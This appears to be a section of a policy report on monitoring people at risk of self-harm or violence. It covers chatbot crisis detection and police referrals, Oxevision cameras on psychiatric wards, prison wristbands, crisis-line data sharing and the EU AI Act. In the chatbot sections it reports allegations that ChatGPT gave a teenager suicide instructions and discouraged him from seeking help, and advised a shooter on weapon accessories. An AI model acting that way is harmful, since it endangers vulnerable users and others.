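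Chatbots also operate at a larger scale than crisis lines. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is 150,000 people a week for every 100 million users, and ChatGPT has several hundred million. The 988 network received roughly 115,000 contacts a week over the period that GAO counted, many of them from people who were not suicidal. The comparison is loose because ChatGPT's users live all over the world, but it seems unlikely that any crisis line could take all the users who show these signs.

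The 0.15% figure comes from a detector, and small error rates can distort such estimates when the event is rare. If the true share of users were 0.05%, a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of only 0.1% would flag about 0.145% of users. Without a correction for false positives, the estimate would be almost three times the true share. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures considerably, and acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. It does not publish the sensitivity or the false positive rate, which an outsider would need to judge the estimate.

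### What follows a flag about self-harm

The mildest response is to change what the chatbot says. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions for suicide, suggest a helpline and encourage the user to talk to someone they trust. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that the company also began automatically passing some conversations with signs of acute distress to slower "reasoning" models, which OpenAI found applied its safety guidelines more consistently.

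Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, runs a separate classifier over conversations in its consumer app. When the classifier finds signs of suicidal thoughts, the app shows a banner with helplines for the user's country. Fiction about suicide or a question about how to help a friend can also trigger the banner. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, users can dismiss the banner, and it won't reappear for about two hours. Anthropic doesn't penalise the account or send the conversation to the helpline. The company would rather show the banner unnecessarily than miss someone, which is sensible because a user who doesn't need it can dismiss it in a second or two.

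Google's Gemini chatbot shows a similar "Help is available" panel. In 2026, Google announced in *An update on our mental health work* a "one-touch" link to crisis hotline resources for conversations that suggest a suicidal crisis.

These links still raise the question of consent, because the services they lead to may send help without the user's agreement. Anthropic explains on its help page that helplines generally keep conversations confidential but may make an exception when they see an immediate, serious danger. A user who reads only the banner may not know this.

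OpenAI may alert other people as well as showing the user a banner. If a parent has linked their account to a teenager's, the parent may get a message when the system and human reviewers find possible signs of acute distress. Adults can choose a trusted contact instead. OpenAI aims to review those cases within an hour and leaves the content of the chat out of the notice. An hour is too slow for someone who has already taken an overdose, though it is quick for someone thinking about suicide next week. The notice can also go to the wrong person, because a teenager whose distress comes from a violent parent can't choose a kinder contact as an adult can.

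In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* stated that the company was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy. This is nearly the opposite of 988's policy. One good reason for the difference is that a 988 counsellor has asked the caller about their intentions, whereas OpenAI's reviewers are reading a conversation they took no part in, which could be fiction. The drawback is that OpenAI might know of an attempt in progress and only urge the user to call an ambulance.

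### How well the replies work

The companies publish much more about their chatbots' replies than about their detectors. The table shows how often replies met each company's own standard in tests from late 2025.

| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: over 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm or suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Anthropic: single messages with a clear risk | 97.2% | 98.6% |
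| Anthropic: conversations over several turns | 56% | 86% |
| Anthropic: taking over a real conversation midway | 36% | 91% |

Both companies have released newer models since. The rows can't be compared with each other because each company wrote its own test and OpenAI deliberately chose conversations that were likely to go wrong. Anthropic's figures do show, however, that a single alarming message is easier to handle than a conversation that drifts towards suicide over an evening, as many real ones presumably do.

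It is also hard to agree on what counts as a good reply. The clinicians who graded OpenAI's answers agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. A score of 91% from an automated grader therefore means that the replies follow OpenAI's written guidelines, not that nine clinicians out of ten would approve of them. Neither company's test measures whether anyone felt better or called a helpline. Common Sense Media, which tests products for families, found that Claude provides crisis resources when users signal self-harm but does not reliably judge when to inform, when to listen and when to refer. It advises teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support. (Anthropic requires users to be adults.)

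OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes notes meant to address danger that builds up over several conversations. A model writes these short notes about earlier signs of serious risk, and they are kept for a limited time. In tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean going from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note could attribute a fictional character's plan to the user, and ChatGPT may then treat harmless requests with suspicion.

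The best-known failure came before most of these measures. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after long exchanges with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions and discouraged him from seeking help from his family, according to Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* (2025). If so, better detection alone would not have been enough, because the chatbot was making the danger worse. OpenAI reports that a court has since combined several mental health cases about ChatGPT into one proceeding in California.

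### Threats to other people

The case for privacy is weaker when a user threatens someone else. A suicidal user is both the one in danger and the one whose privacy is at stake, so a company can reasonably give weight to what that user wants. The target of a planned attack has agreed to nothing and can't take precautions without a warning.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how automated systems flag an account and trained staff then read the conversation in context. The staff can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. If investigators find an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police. A case can meet the criteria even if the user never mentions a target, a weapon or a date. Most cases end before the police are notified, with either a ban or no action.

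OpenAI published this account in April 2026, two months after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On 10 February, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, including five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI's systems had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities", according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). The company considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), decided that the account did not meet its threshold for doing so, and banned her. It contacted the RCMP only after the shooting, as the force confirmed in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026).

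The detector flagged her about eight months before the shooting, but the response failed. eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* reports that she opened a second account after the ban, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had named her. Even a ban that works prevents the company from seeing whether the person's plans are becoming more serious, and nobody else has taken over watching.

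Who decided not to tell the police is in dispute. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, alleging that the company's reviewers recommended telling the RCMP and its leaders refused, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026). No court has tested this allegation. If it is false, the threshold was at fault, but if it is true, the reviewers did their job and were overruled, so a better classifier or more training for reviewers would not have helped.

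Under its published rule in the summer of 2025, OpenAI might refer a case to police if it involved an "imminent threat" of serious physical harm to others. An attack eight months away is not imminent in any ordinary sense, so reviewers could have applied the rule correctly and still not referred the account. OpenAI has since told the Canadian government that it would refer the same account under its new rules.

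According to the lawsuit, one phone call "could have prevented the tragedy". That is possible, but the police would have needed to find grounds to act in June, and the effect would have had to last until February. OpenAI wants a court in British Columbia to hear the related claims by victims and families, partly because the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. Although OpenAI is arguing about where to hold a trial, it fairly points to other institutions that might have intervened.

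Outsiders can't judge how alarming the conversations were, because OpenAI has not released them. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026) reports that the province's privacy commissioner asked for information in February, opened an investigation in June and ordered the company to produce documents in September. OpenAI is challenging that order in court. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a November media report alleging that ChatGPT advised the shooter on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories and took part in graphic violent fantasies. If the allegation is true, the most obvious remedy is for the chatbot to refuse, which would not require anyone to predict an attack.

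### Reports to the police that turn out wrong

A lower threshold for reporting users to police would catch more people like Van Rootselaar but also send police to more people who were never going to hurt anyone. The ratio of mistaken to correct reports is unknown. If, for example, OpenAI banned 2,000 users a year for violent content and two of them would go on to attack someone, reporting all 2,000 would mean 999 mistaken reports for each correct one. Some of the resulting police visits would do no harm, and some might uncover a different problem, but a few would bring armed officers to the home of a horror writer or a teenager who had been showing off.

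Mistaken reports to the police are hard to document because a harmless user may never learn why the police came. Failures to report are easier to find, since reporters and lawyers check whether the company had flagged the user after somebody dies. OpenAI's description of its process doesn't give the number of referrals or the share that the police found justified.

Companies therefore have a strong reason to report more. *Anthropic's new privacy policy*, a critical commentary on the forum LessWrong, counts more than twenty cases alleging that OpenAI failed to act on users moving towards violence or suicide. The commentary suggests that Anthropic most likely changed its own terms for fear of similar lawsuits, though this is a guess. Since 8 July 2026, those terms have allowed the company to give users' conversations to the police without a court order, on a "good faith belief", according to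 Tech Jack Solutions' *Anthropic Consumer Privacy Policy Takes Effect July 8*. The change covers individual subscribers and free users but not business accounts. The terms don't show how often Anthropic discloses conversations. Yearly counts of referrals, with what the police found in each case, would show whether either company reports too many people or too few.

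## What monitored people say, and whether they can refuse

Someone who doesn't want ChatGPT to scan their conversations for signs of danger can stop using it, but a patient on a locked psychiatric ward can't get away from a camera in her bedroom. A prisoner who refuses a wristband may lose a sentence reduction. An operator therefore needs more than a signature to claim that these people agreed to be monitored.

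### What valid consent needs

Consent to monitoring requires four things. The person must know what the system records, who can see the records and how staff may respond. They must have the mental capacity to understand and weigh this information and communicate a choice. They must be able to refuse without penalty. They must also be able to change their mind later and have the system switched off.

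In jail, the freedom to refuse is usually the weakest part of consent, because the officers who offer the wristband also control the prisoner's daily life. Prisoners may also lack the capacity to consent. A new arrival in severe withdrawal may be too confused to decide on the first night but able to decide by the third, so a jail that fits the band on arrival should ask again later.

A patient who is not free to leave a ward may still have the capacity to decide about a camera, because capacity is assessed for each decision at the time it is made. But the staff who ask for her consent also help decide when she can go home. She may agree to a camera she hates because she thinks they will see a refusal as a symptom.

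In an acute crisis, the main obstacle is lack of time. Someone who has just taken an overdose won't read a privacy policy, but they could take in one sentence saying that the service may send an ambulance without their agreement. Withdrawing is also difficult, because a counsellor may reasonably treat a texter's silence as a sign of danger and call emergency services.

A hospital or jail that doesn't have a person's valid consent to monitoring may still have a duty to protect their life. Monitoring justified by this duty has to be necessary, meaning that the danger is real and monitoring is likely to reduce it. Staff also have to choose the least restrictive measure that would work, review the decision regularly and stop when the reasons for it no longer apply.

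Evidence of benefit therefore matters more when a hospital overrides a refusal than when a patient agrees. A patient may sensibly choose a camera because she sleeps better when nobody opens the door, even if the camera has never prevented an injury. If the hospital keeps it on against her wishes for her safety, it needs good reason to think the camera makes her safer.

### Oxevision

The fullest public record of these problems concerns Oxevision, a camera system in the bedrooms of English psychiatric wards. Its infrared camera can measure a patient's pulse and breathing, even under a duvet, according to Democracy for Sale's *Is it safe?*. The patient-led campaign Stop Oxevision says in an open letter that the system also alerts staff when a patient is out of view or in the bathroom, or when somebody else enters the room. These alerts are based on positions and events, so the system doesn't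 have to infer a patient's mood, which is difficult. Hospitals still use such systems partly to try to prevent self-harm and violence.

Oxevision's maker, Oxehealth, now calls itself LIO Health. Williamson (2026) reports in *‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts* that the company originally marketed the system for detention, including police custody and prisons, in a collaboration with the Korean video surveillance company Hanwha Vision. Estimates of Oxevision's current use range from about 40% to half of England's mental health trusts, the National Health Service (NHS) organisations that run these wards.

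Patients who refuse the camera are still checked by staff. Oxford Health's patient leaflet, *Oxevision camera-sensors and the care in your room*, says staff have to check every patient at least once an hour, day and night. The trust's *Easy Read* version tells patients that they can choose between checks by the camera and checks by staff, and that the camera means staff won't need to wake them as often. Patients have a real choice as long as staff respect their answer.

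Patients also need to know what the camera records, because someone who thinks it takes a brief look every hour has not agreed to continuous recording. In October 2025, a lawyer at a public inquiry asked Laura Cozens, LIO's head of patient safety, whether filming a patient 24 hours a day was a very significant invasion of privacy, and she replied, "Possibly, yes". NSUN (2025), a network led by users of mental health services, says that this was the first time the company had conceded that the system records patients around the clock, and that many patients never learn that it does.

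### Evidence that the cameras help

The consultancy SQW reviewed the evidence for the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health care in England. The resulting report, *Exploring evidence regarding vision-based monitoring in inpatient mental health units* (2025), covers 68 documents and 11 interviews, many from people or organisations firmly for or against the cameras. Most of the evidence on self-harm came from one study, in which self-harm in bedrooms fell by 44% and bedroom incidents involving ligatures fell by 48%. One trust also reported a 26% fall in restraint in four psychiatric intensive care units.

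Falls that large would be a strong argument for the cameras if the cameras caused them, but both self-harm figures cover only bedrooms. For example, a ward might have 100 incidents a year in bedrooms and 50 elsewhere. If bedroom incidents fell by 44 but 30 of those moved to places without cameras, the total would fall by only 14, or about 9%. The review also includes patients' experiences suggesting that the cameras could increase the risk of self-harm or change its form.

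The Lampard Inquiry is investigating more than 2,000 deaths of people under mental health services in Essex between 2000 and 2023. It asked two Oxford statisticians, Christl Donnelly and Maria Christodoulou, to appraise 45 papers on Oxevision. They told the inquiry that comparing a ward before and after installation gives weak evidence (Lampard Inquiry, 2026). Donnelly also described trials in which one group gets an intervention before another. That design would suit a trust that plans to put cameras in all its wards, because the wards still waiting could serve as a comparison.

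GMJ News' *Mental Health Monitoring Tech Lacks Clinical Evidence, UK Inquiry Finds* (2026) reports expert testimony that there is no peer-reviewed clinical trial evidence that the system prevents harm. The Inquiry itself did not make this finding, despite the headline.

A systematic review for NHS England, the body that oversees the health service, found that current evidence does not support using surveillance technology on mental health wards to improve safety, improve care or reduce costs. NSUN cites a 2024 systematic review that judged the research to be generally low in quality and found declared conflicts of interest in 28.1% of the studies. A conflict of interest doesn't make a result wrong, but researchers decide which wards to compare and which incidents to count, and someone with a stake in the product may find it easy to justify choices that favour it.

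The site that carries the Stop Oxevision campaign's statement, *Whose job is it anyway?* (2026), also links to a critique of a meta-analysis. According to the critique's title, Oxevision had no statistically significant association with four of five measures of patient safety. That is a poor result for the cameras, but it doesn't prove they have no effect, since studies can be too small to detect one.

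LIO replies that unmonitored bedrooms are dangerous for acutely ill patients. The company told Williamson that on the Essex trust's wards alone, the system had flagged 935 ligature incidents and 436 self-harm events, helping staff to save lives. Cozens told the Inquiry that the system had supported staff in 1,774 incidents in which patients could otherwise have come to serious harm. Hourly checks leave patients unobserved for long periods, so some of these alerts quite likely prevented an injury or a death. But the figures have the same gaps as the jails' counts of rescues.

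Alerts also help only if staff respond to them. Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry* quotes Nina Ali, a solicitor for families at the Inquiry, on the death of Elise Sebastian. According to Ali, staff muted alerts and left Sebastian alone for nearly 30 minutes before they found her unresponsive. Stop Oxevision's letter also cites Oxehealth's own "patient story", in which staff delayed their response to a ligature because it looked loose on the video. These cases show how a camera could make a patient less safe even when it detects the danger correctly, if staff rely on the screen instead of checking in person. They don't show how often cameras delay staff.

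### What patients say about the cameras

Former patients told the BBC they were so frightened of the cameras that they slept in corridors, bathrooms and even outside. One of them, Sophina, said in the BBC's *'Filming me sleep on ward made my mental health worse'* that it "felt like this invisible person was following me". When a patient sleeps in a corridor to escape the camera, staff get no readings and she doesn't get the undisturbed night it was supposed to give her.

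Sophie Alderman, 27, killed herself in an Essex hospital in August 2022 while Oxevision was monitoring her. Her mother, Tammy Smith, said that Alderman's illness had contributed to a fear of being spied on, and told the Inquiry that the monitoring had made her paranoia worse. Smith's testimony can't establish how much the camera contributed to the death. A nurse would normally try to reassure a patient who believed that someone was secretly watching her, but on a ward with these cameras the patient might be right. Staff could have asked whether the camera would worsen Alderman's fear before they switched it on.

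Privacy is a separate complaint. Stop Oxevision points out that staff knock before entering, but a patient who is undressing can't tell whether anyone has opened the video. The Essex trust accepted at the Inquiry that little apart from its own policies would stop staff from viewing the video for malicious reasons. Rethink Mental Illness' *Our position on Oxevision, the new monitoring system in mental health units* (2023) adds that some patients' religions forbid people of another gender from observing them.

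The same charity acknowledges that some people might prefer a camera to having someone disturb their sleep. Oxford Health told the Inquiry that feedback from its patients and staff had been generally positive, though its analysis was limited in scope and hindered by the loss of some clinical systems.

NSUN objects that the patients in the company's examples are often reassured because they overestimate what the system can do. If so, this misunderstanding undermines their consent. A patient who believes a nurse is constantly watching may accept the camera for protection she isn't getting, and may wait for help instead of calling for it.

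It isn't clear how common either reaction is. Frightened patients have more reason to join a campaign than patients who slept well, and a trust that asks for feedback from people still in its care may hear too little criticism. *Patients Warn That Mental Health Surveillance Could Undermine Care* (Sears, 2026) describes newer research in which both patients and nurses feared that video monitoring would cause mistrust and replace human care. The nurses' agreement is useful because they are less likely than patients to object simply to being filmed in bed. Even so, these fears are weaker evidence than a record of monitoring's actual effects.

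### What happened when patients objected

A patient known as Miss B asked the Essex trust to turn off the camera in her room, but it did not. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about the NHS, partly upheld her complaint in spring 2026. It found that the trust had not asked for her consent or told her enough about the system, and had not kept adequate records of how staff used it in her care. The ombudsman concluded that the camera had worsened her anxiety and fear. It told the trust to pay her £925, and the trust apologised.

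At the Inquiry the previous October, the trust's representative had admitted that staff relied on patients' "implicit consent" on admission. This is hard to defend because many patients on the ward did not choose to come in, and even those who did had not agreed to a camera above their bed just by asking for admission.

Some hospitals were more open about ignoring refusals. Stop Oxevision's letter quotes a policy from a trust in Rotherham, Doncaster and South Humber, under which staff should note a patient's objection but "NOT" act on it "at this stage".

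The Lampard Inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026) sets out the evidence other trusts have since given about their own rules. The Essex row below draws on Stop Oxevision's *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026). Staff use seclusion rooms to isolate a patient, usually because they think other people are at risk. Police can bring someone in a mental health crisis to a section 136 suite.

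| Trust | Where it uses Oxevision | Does it ask for consent? | Can a patient refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essex | Bedrooms | Yes, under a policy adopted after Miss B's case | Yes, the system stays off without informed consent |
| Oxford Health | 25 of 26 mental health wards | Yes | Yes, unless the patient lacks capacity and clinicians think the camera is in their best interests; seclusion has its own exceptions |
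| East London | Seclusion rooms only | Not always | Only if clinicians agree |
| North East London | Seclusion rooms and section 136 suites | No general requirement in these rooms | The system is on by default |
| South London and Maudsley | Nowhere since 2022 | It did not | Patients in the seclusion room could object |

A written rule on consent may achieve little, as North East London's experience shows. The trust's first procedure did not require consent. A version from October 2023 left the camera off by default in ordinary bedrooms and required patients to opt in. In July 2025, an internal review still found little evidence that patients' consent had been fully informed, voluntary and free from coercion. The review recommended removing the system from all bedrooms and, in stages, from seclusion rooms and section 136 suites. The trust has stopped using it on most wards, but a later paper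 recommended keeping it in seclusion rooms and section 136 suites to monitor vital signs.

Patients therefore have the least say over monitoring in seclusion rooms, where they are most confined. The trusts' reason is that entering a seclusion room to take a patient's pulse can endanger both the patient and the nurse.

### When a hospital overrides a refusal

East London's trust gives the fullest defence of monitoring without consent. Its director of nursing, Evah Marufu, told the Inquiry that patients in seclusion are often too unwell or distressed to discuss it meaningfully, and that asking for consent every time could delay safety monitoring and worsen their distress. She also argued that the system allows basic checks by less restrictive means.

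This is a fair argument for the first few hours. If the alternative is for several staff to enter the room and hold a patient still while a nurse takes his pulse, a camera may well be gentler. The argument weakens as the patient recovers. The trust has no standard process for seeking consent, so there is no set time to ask a patient who was incoherent at first whether he minds the camera.

Oxford Health's rule for seclusion is narrower. Staff can monitor a patient without consent only if the patient lacks capacity and is either refusing physical checks or posing a significant risk to others, and the clinical team agrees. This at least requires staff to give reasons specific to the patient.

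NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care*, in use since 2025, takes a similar approach for all NHS mental health wards. Staff should always seek consent from patients who have capacity, and should never apply a technology to everyone on a ward by default. If a patient lacks capacity and nobody has legal authority to decide for them, staff have to make and document a decision about the patient's best interests, and have to seek consent if the patient regains capacity. The care plan should state why the technology is in use, when staff will next review it and how the patient can withdraw.

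The principles also rule out using technology to make up for low staffing by reducing the time staff spend with patients. Trusts report saving staff time as one of the main benefits of the technology, but this helps patients only if staff spend some of the saved time with them.

CQC's *Brief guide*, written for its inspectors, is less demanding about detained patients than NHS England's rule. It says hospitals should follow the code of practice on detention and consider these patients' views, and it mentions consent or a best-interests assessment for everyone else. A hospital could consider a detained patient's views and still leave the camera on, so NHS England's rule protects her better if she has capacity.

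Rachel Harger, a solicitor for Stop Oxevision, thinks better consent forms will not be enough. She told Williamson that "consent is not a cure-all" because patients can meaningfully agree only to something that is clinically justified and properly explained. She is right about the explanation, but requiring clinical justification is too strict. People agree to unproven treatments in clinical trials, and a patient could reasonably accept an unproven camera if staff told her the evidence was weak and she could have a nurse instead. Harger's argument is much stronger against a hospital that overrides a refusal.

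Regulators have been slow to act on these cases. NHS England wrote to trusts about their use of the cameras in September 2023. Stop Oxevision reports that it later referred ten trusts to the CQC, after a review by the campaign's unpaid volunteers. In February 2025, Rethink Mental Illness called for a pause until trusts could show that they followed the new principles. *ICO watchdog opens inquiry into cameras in mental health patients' bedrooms* (Weaver, 2026) reports that the Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees data protection, is investigating how the company collects, keeps and uses patients' data. Even if the investigation finds no fault with the company's data handling, that would not show that the cameras help anyone.

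On 20 October 2026, lawyers for bereaved families asked the Lampard Inquiry to recommend suspending the cameras across England (EconoTimes, *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension*, 2026). The inquiry's final report is not due until 2027, but its chair, Kate Lampard, had said she would make interim recommendations on anything that "might pose an urgent risk to patient safety" (Patient Safety Learning, *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks*, 2026).

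A sudden suspension could also carry risks if wards have come to depend on the alerts. Lawyers for Stop Oxevision and other participants had earlier asked for the Essex trust to safely stop using the system within three months, which would give wards time to bring back in-person checks.

### Wristbands in custody

Prisoners have less power to refuse than most patients. Dorchester reports that Florida prisoners who refuse a health-monitoring wristband lose privileges and "gain time", which is time off a sentence for good behaviour. Refusing may therefore keep them in prison longer.

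A jail could instead offer a reward for wearing the band, such as extra phone calls, so a prisoner who declined would be no worse off than before. It can be hard to tell a reward from a penalty, since a jail could cut everyone's calls and then offer them back to those who wear the band. But taking away time a prisoner has earned is plainly a penalty, and agreement obtained that way is not valid consent.

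Dorchester argues that punishing refusal also contradicts the bands' official purpose of benefiting the wearer. A sheriff could answer that people sometimes refuse things that would save their lives, and could point to the deaths of people without bands in Albuquerque's jail. But that answer relies on the duty to protect life, so the jail would have to show that the particular prisoner is in danger. It could justify some pressure on a prisoner during severe withdrawal, but not a standing penalty for every healthy prisoner in a state.

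Prisoners can have sensible reasons to refuse. Dorchester warns that hard plastic bands the wearer can't take off may cause swelling, numbness, bruising and blisters. Wearers usually can't see their own health data, and some bands record location. Officials could use the location record to infer gang membership from who someone stands near, or prosecutors could use it in court against a person awaiting trial. If a jail gave readings only to medical staff and kept no location history, it would remove the worry about officials and prosecutors using the data, and more people might agree to wear the band.

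There seem to be few surveys of the people who wear these bands or the officers who answer the alerts. Most public accounts come from officials, suppliers and outside critics, so it is unclear how many wearers feel safer, how many would take the band off if they could, and whether officers trust the alerts. Independent interviewers would have to ask, preferably speaking to prisoners after release, because a prisoner may not complain about a wristband to an officer who can punish him for removing it.

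According to NSUN, a 2023 report from England's chief inspector of prisons called Oxevision "intrusive and unnecessary" as a routine practice. This is one of the few outside judgements about monitoring people in detention, and it does not rule out using Oxevision for a particular person at high risk.

### Crisis conversations as data

People who contact a crisis line can at least end the conversation, but they can't take back what they have already written. In January 2022, Politico reported that Crisis Text Line had shared anonymised conversation data with Loris, a for-profit company it had created, which used the data to develop customer service software. Crisis Text Line defended the arrangement at first but ended it within days.

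The defence relied on anonymity and on terms of service that texters had accepted. Removing names makes texters harder to identify, but a person may object to a company profiting from what they wrote in a crisis even if nobody could trace the words to them. Probably few texters in crisis read the terms closely enough to learn that this might happen.

The argument for the arrangement was that Loris would share some of its revenue with the charity, which could then have answered more people. Many texters might have agreed to that if someone had asked them clearly. *The One-Way Mirror* (2016), an Ipsos MORI study for the Wellcome Trust, found that many British people would accept companies using health data for research with a clear public benefit, but not for marketing or insurance. Customer service software has little to do with health, so it is probably closer to the uses they rejected. The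 study did not cover crisis lines, however, and texters may feel more protective of their messages than patients do of their blood test results.

Protecting life may justify having software read a message immediately, without a proper discussion, but it can't justify giving the message to another company a year later. Before sharing messages, a service could ask texters for permission a week after they write, when they are more likely to be able to think about it, and treat no answer as a no. It would have less data, and the people who agreed might differ from those who didn't, but the delay would harm nobody.

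In its letter, Stop Oxevision says that clear video clips from the bedroom cameras may go to the company's storage, where employees can view them to check how the equipment is working. A patient who agrees to let a nurse see her asleep has not necessarily agreed to let the company's employees see her too. NHS England's principles limit the use of such data to the patient's own care unless the patient consents to another use or the law allows it.

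### How monitoring changes behaviour

Paranoia is the best documented effect, because patients, families and an ombudsman have all linked the cameras to greater fear. The Essex trust also agreed at the Inquiry that it should have anticipated the risk of worsening patients' distress. But the evidence consists of individual cases with no comparison group, and many people on these wards were already frightened, so it can't show whether fear became more common after the cameras were installed.

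There is less direct evidence that people hide their distress from monitoring systems. Some volunteers in the pilot for the webcam study by Cowen and colleagues said they had held back their reactions, although they were only watching short videos at home. A prisoner who expects officers at his cell door if he looks upset has a much stronger reason to keep his face still. At Moose Lake, staff thought fights had moved away from the microphones. Both cases make it plausible that suicidal people conceal their feelings from a camera, but neither shows that they do.

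Most of the evidence on people avoiding help comes from crisis lines, where fear of a police visit is common, but nobody knows how many people it keeps from calling. A patient on a ward might similarly stop telling nurses about bad nights because she fears they will keep the camera on for longer.

Monitoring could also change behaviour for the better. An alert when somebody enters a patient's room might deter an assault, and a patient who sleeps through the night may be calmer the next day. A trial that introduced cameras ward by ward could measure sleep and assaults alongside self-harm, and ask patients after discharge whether they had hidden anything from staff. Counting alerts alone would not be enough, because alerts could fall either because patients feel better or because they have learned to cry in the bathroom.

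## What the law allows

People who can't refuse monitoring depend on the law to limit it. The European Union (EU) has the most detailed rules on software that infers emotions. In the United States, the main limits come from court decisions about police stops and prisons. The United Kingdom is planning a new law.

### The EU's definition

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an emotion recognition system as AI "for the purpose of identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" of people from their biometric data. *What is an Emotion Recognition System under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird, splits this definition into three elements: the purpose, the emotion or intention, and the biometric data. A system that lacks any one of them falls outside the definition.

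Biometric data here means data obtained by processing someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as an image of their face. The Act doesn't require the data to identify the person, so the definition can cover a recording of someone shouting even if they can't be identified from it. There is some doubt about this because Recital 14, one of the Act's explanatory notes, ties the term to EU data protection law, which does require identification. But the same recital mentions emotion recognition as a use of biometric data. Many emotion detectors don't need to identify anyone, so the narrower interpretation would exempt much of what the rules seem meant to cover.

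Physical states such as pain and fatigue don't count as emotions, according to another note, ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system*. The note also excludes detecting obvious expressions or movements, such as a smile or a raised voice, from emotion recognition unless the system uses them to infer an emotion. According to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*, software that detects a smile is not recognising an emotion unless it concludes that the person is happy.

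### The ban and the lighter rules

The Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, it allows emotion recognition but classifies it as "high-risk". The maker of such a system must manage risks, document the system and let people oversee it. A public body must assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no minimum, and it doesn't require evidence that the system makes people safer.

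The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the high-risk duties (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that emotion recognition is in use | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, including emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
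| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

The duty to tell people has an exception for systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crimes. Assault is a crime, so a prison could claim the exception for a microphone that detects aggression. The exception would be harder to claim for a wristband meant to prevent suicide. Until December 2027, the Act may in practice give no protection to a prisoner near an aggression-detecting microphone, although EU data protection law still applies. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

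### Four systems under the Act

The table applies these rules to systems like those in earlier sections, supposing that someone used them in an EU country.

| System | Emotion recognition? | Banned? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison microphone | Yes if it infers anger or fear, no if it only labels shouting | Not for prisoners | Yes, if it infers emotions |
| Jail wristband | Not for pulse or blood oxygen, probably for "stress" | Not for prisoners | Probably for stress; the rest may count as a medical device |
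| Crisis-line text classifier | No, if it uses only the words | No | Possibly, as emergency triage |
| Software that scores officers | Not from transcripts, probably if it rates calmness from voice or video | Only where it infers an officer's emotions | Yes, as monitoring of workers |

Whether the microphone falls under the legal definition of emotion recognition depends partly on how its maker describes it. Axis sells software that labels a sound as a shout, whereas Louroe promises to detect anger and fear. Sales material counts towards a system's intended purpose, so a supplier could take its product out of the definition by removing "anger" from the brochure and the alert, without changing how the software scores a voice. A prison that then used the shout alerts to infer anger could take on the maker's legal duties.

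Text analysis falls outside the definition. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* lists emotions inferred from written text among the uses that the ban does not cover, because words are not biometric data. But typing patterns can be biometric data, and HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the ban covers inferring emotions from keystrokes. A crisis line could score the words "I've taken the pills" without using emotion recognition, but software that also scored the texter's typing rhythm might meet the definition.

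This distinction is odd because a message can reveal more about someone's intentions than their voice or face. It also gives developers a way around the ban. An employer who wants to know which officers sound angry could transcribe their speech and analyse the transcript.

Other rules fill some of the gap. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that classify emergency calls, set priorities for sending emergency services or triage emergency patients. The list probably covers a classifier that helps decide who gets an ambulance, but it is less clear whether it covers one that only reorders a queue for counsellors. A suicide-risk score attached to an identifiable person is also health data, which EU law protects more strictly than most personal data.

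### Staff and prisoners

The law protects prison staff better than prisoners against software that infers emotions. A prison could use a microphone to find out who is angry in the prisoners' showers, but not in the staff room.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret the exceptions to the workplace ban narrowly. Safety means protecting life and health, and an employer can't use the medical exception to justify general stress monitoring. A jail could therefore track prisoners' stress levels but not its officers'.

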